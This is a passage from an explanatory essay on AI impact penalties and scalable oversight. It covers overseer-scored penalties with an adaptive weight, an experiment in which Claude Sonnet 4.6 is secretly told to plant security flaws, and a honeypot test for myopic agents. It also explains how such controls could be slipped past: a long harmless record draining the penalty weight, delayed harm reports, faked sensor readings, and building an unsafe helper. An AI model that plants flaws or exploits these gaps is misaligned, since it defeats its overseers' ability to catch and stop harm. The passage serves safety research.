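AUP has since influenced work on current AI systems, which are too complex for anyone to calculate attainable utilities in full. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models. The main system proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing, and gives each action a a utility U(a). Each overseer then scores every action. The penalty is

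Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for the action and a₀ is the default. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a).

This could remove one of AUP's difficulties with probes, because an overseer could read the launch plan and object without calculating anyone's future options. Suppose ten overseers score actions from 0 to 1, and all of them give 0.1 to staying at home and 1 to an independent launch. The penalty is 9, so if utility also runs from 0 to 1, any penalty weight above 0.11 stops the launch. For this to work, the overseers would have to understand what the probes would do and think it mattered.

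Overman and Bayati also replace the fixed penalty weight with one that changes after every decision:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm from the latest action on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the designer will accept, and η controls how quickly the weight changes. The weight rises when harm is above α and falls when it is below. After t + 1 decisions, average harm is provably at most α plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + 1), even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless and that every other action receives at least some penalty.

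In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems, each with a different amount of work. Half the time, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each fix and a few random files from the project. Without oversight, the system chose a flawed fix in 55% of cases and solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 5%, it chose a flawed fix in 5.0% of cases but solved only 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the least thorough fix would have solved 12%.

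The method also worked in text adventure games, where harm meant avoidable ethical violations. In one game, a target of 10% produced a violation rate of 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. With a target of 5%, the rate after 100 steps was 6.2%.

These experiments are much closer to current AI systems than the gridworlds are, and the software test includes an agent working against its overseers. Neither experiment involves replication or anything as permanent as a launch.

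The guarantee is also unsuitable for probes because it limits average harm over many decisions. A system that made 300 decisions and launched independent probes once would have a failure rate of 0.33%, which is below 1%, the strictest target in the software test.

The weight also rises only after harm has occurred. With the software test's settings and a target of 5%, one harmful decision raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless decision lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless decisions cancel out a harmful one. A launcher with a long record of harmless work could therefore have a weight of 0 on the day it launched the probes, and even a unanimous objection from the overseers would then have no effect.

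Delay makes this worse. Overman and Bayati show that if news of harm arrives D decisions late, the limit on average harm rises by D/(t + 1), where t counts decisions. If a system makes one decision a day and learns of the harm 42 years later, when its probes reach the nearest star, the added term would take about 840 years to fall to 0.05. They acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and suggest combining it with separate monitoring of individual actions.

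### What a trained agent learns from a penalty

Most of these experiments subtract the penalty from the agent's reward, but Turner warns that a trained system may not try to maximise its reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing and picking up rubbish, but doesn't necessarily make it want the button pressed.

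A penalty would likewise weaken the habits that led to it. An agent that lost reward for breaking vases might become careful around vases without learning to estimate its side-effect penalty. Its behaviour at a probe launch would then depend on how far that caution extended to new situations. The launch could score 0.875 under RR or 1 under AUP without the score affecting the agent's decision.

SafeLife gives some evidence of how AUP performs in new situations. When the agent trained and acted in the same eight levels, AUP cut side effects by 48% with almost no loss of reward. When every episode took place in a new level, the best comparable setting cut side effects by 22%. AUP still helped in new levels, but less, and a probe launch differs from a household accident far more than one SafeLife level differs from another.

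Turner's warning mainly concerns agents that learn behaviour directly from reward, as the SafeLife agents did. It applies less to the gridworld agents that planned ahead, because they, like Overman and Bayati's system, calculated the penalty before each action. A designer who wants the score to affect a launch would do better to build the calculation into the decision than to rely on training alone.

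The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner's view, arguing that many learning algorithms do produce agents that aim for reward. Even such an agent would need an accurate estimate of the penalty for something it had never done.

### Baiting a short-sighted agent

Testing a side-effect penalty on a real catastrophe would be reckless because a failed test would cause one. An online proposal, *impact measure testing with honey pots and myopia*, describes a test meant to make an agent reveal a faulty measure before the agent can do serious harm. The designers offer a huge reward R for something drastic, such as blowing up the moon, while ordinary rewards run from 0 to 1. The agent considers only the next few time steps and receives a reward only if its measured impact is below 1.

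If the measure works, blowing up the moon has an impact above 1, so the agent doesn't try. If the agent finds a way to trick the measure, it tries to blow up the moon as soon as its chance of success exceeds 1/R, where R is the reward. With a reward of a million, it would act on a plan with little more than a one-in-a-million chance. The attempt would almost certainly fail, and people would learn that the measure was faulty. A more patient agent would wait for a better plan. The proposal assumes that the agent's chance of success rises gradually instead of jumping from one in a million to 90%.

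Commenters found several problems. The agent might make its sensors falsely report that the moon had exploded, and that result wouldn't help evaluate the measure. A nearly accurate measure could also be more dangerous to test than a poor one, because only a very capable agent would find a way around it. Another commenter imagined the agent building a more powerful helper that stayed safe only for the period the agent cared about. The helper could then cause a catastrophe, which the agent would have no reason to prevent.

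Self-replicating probes could do the same. If the agent considers only the next year, it will ignore everything the probes do after that, as well as any reward for converting a star system, since they would take about 42 years to reach the nearest one. The agent would stay at home whether or not the measure worked, so its designers might wrongly conclude that the penalty had stopped it.

One commenter suggested replacing the fixed cutoff with a reward that loses value rapidly over time. If the reward halved in value each year, it would have to start at more than four trillion to be worth 1 after 42 years. Letting the agent look 42 years ahead would solve that problem, but it would also give the agent time to wait for a better plan, and the test is safe only if the agent acts too soon.

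The designers could instead give the reward at launch. But an agent that already had working probes would probably succeed on its first attempt, and the impact limit might not stop it. In the model world, independent probes score 0.875 under RR and 0.29 under random-goal AUP, both below the limit of 1, so the designers would first have to choose a limit that suits the measure's scale.

A safer variant replaces the moon with a button that explodes a ton of TNT in a desert. Pressing the button is easy and faking the explosion is hard, so if the agent presses it, the measure has failed to register an obvious effect. A similar test for probes is hard to design, because the safe version would use an inert probe, and a good measure should allow that launch. The TNT button could show that RR registers a modest irreversible change, but RR could pass that test and still penalize converting a billion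 star systems less than twice as much as the explosion.
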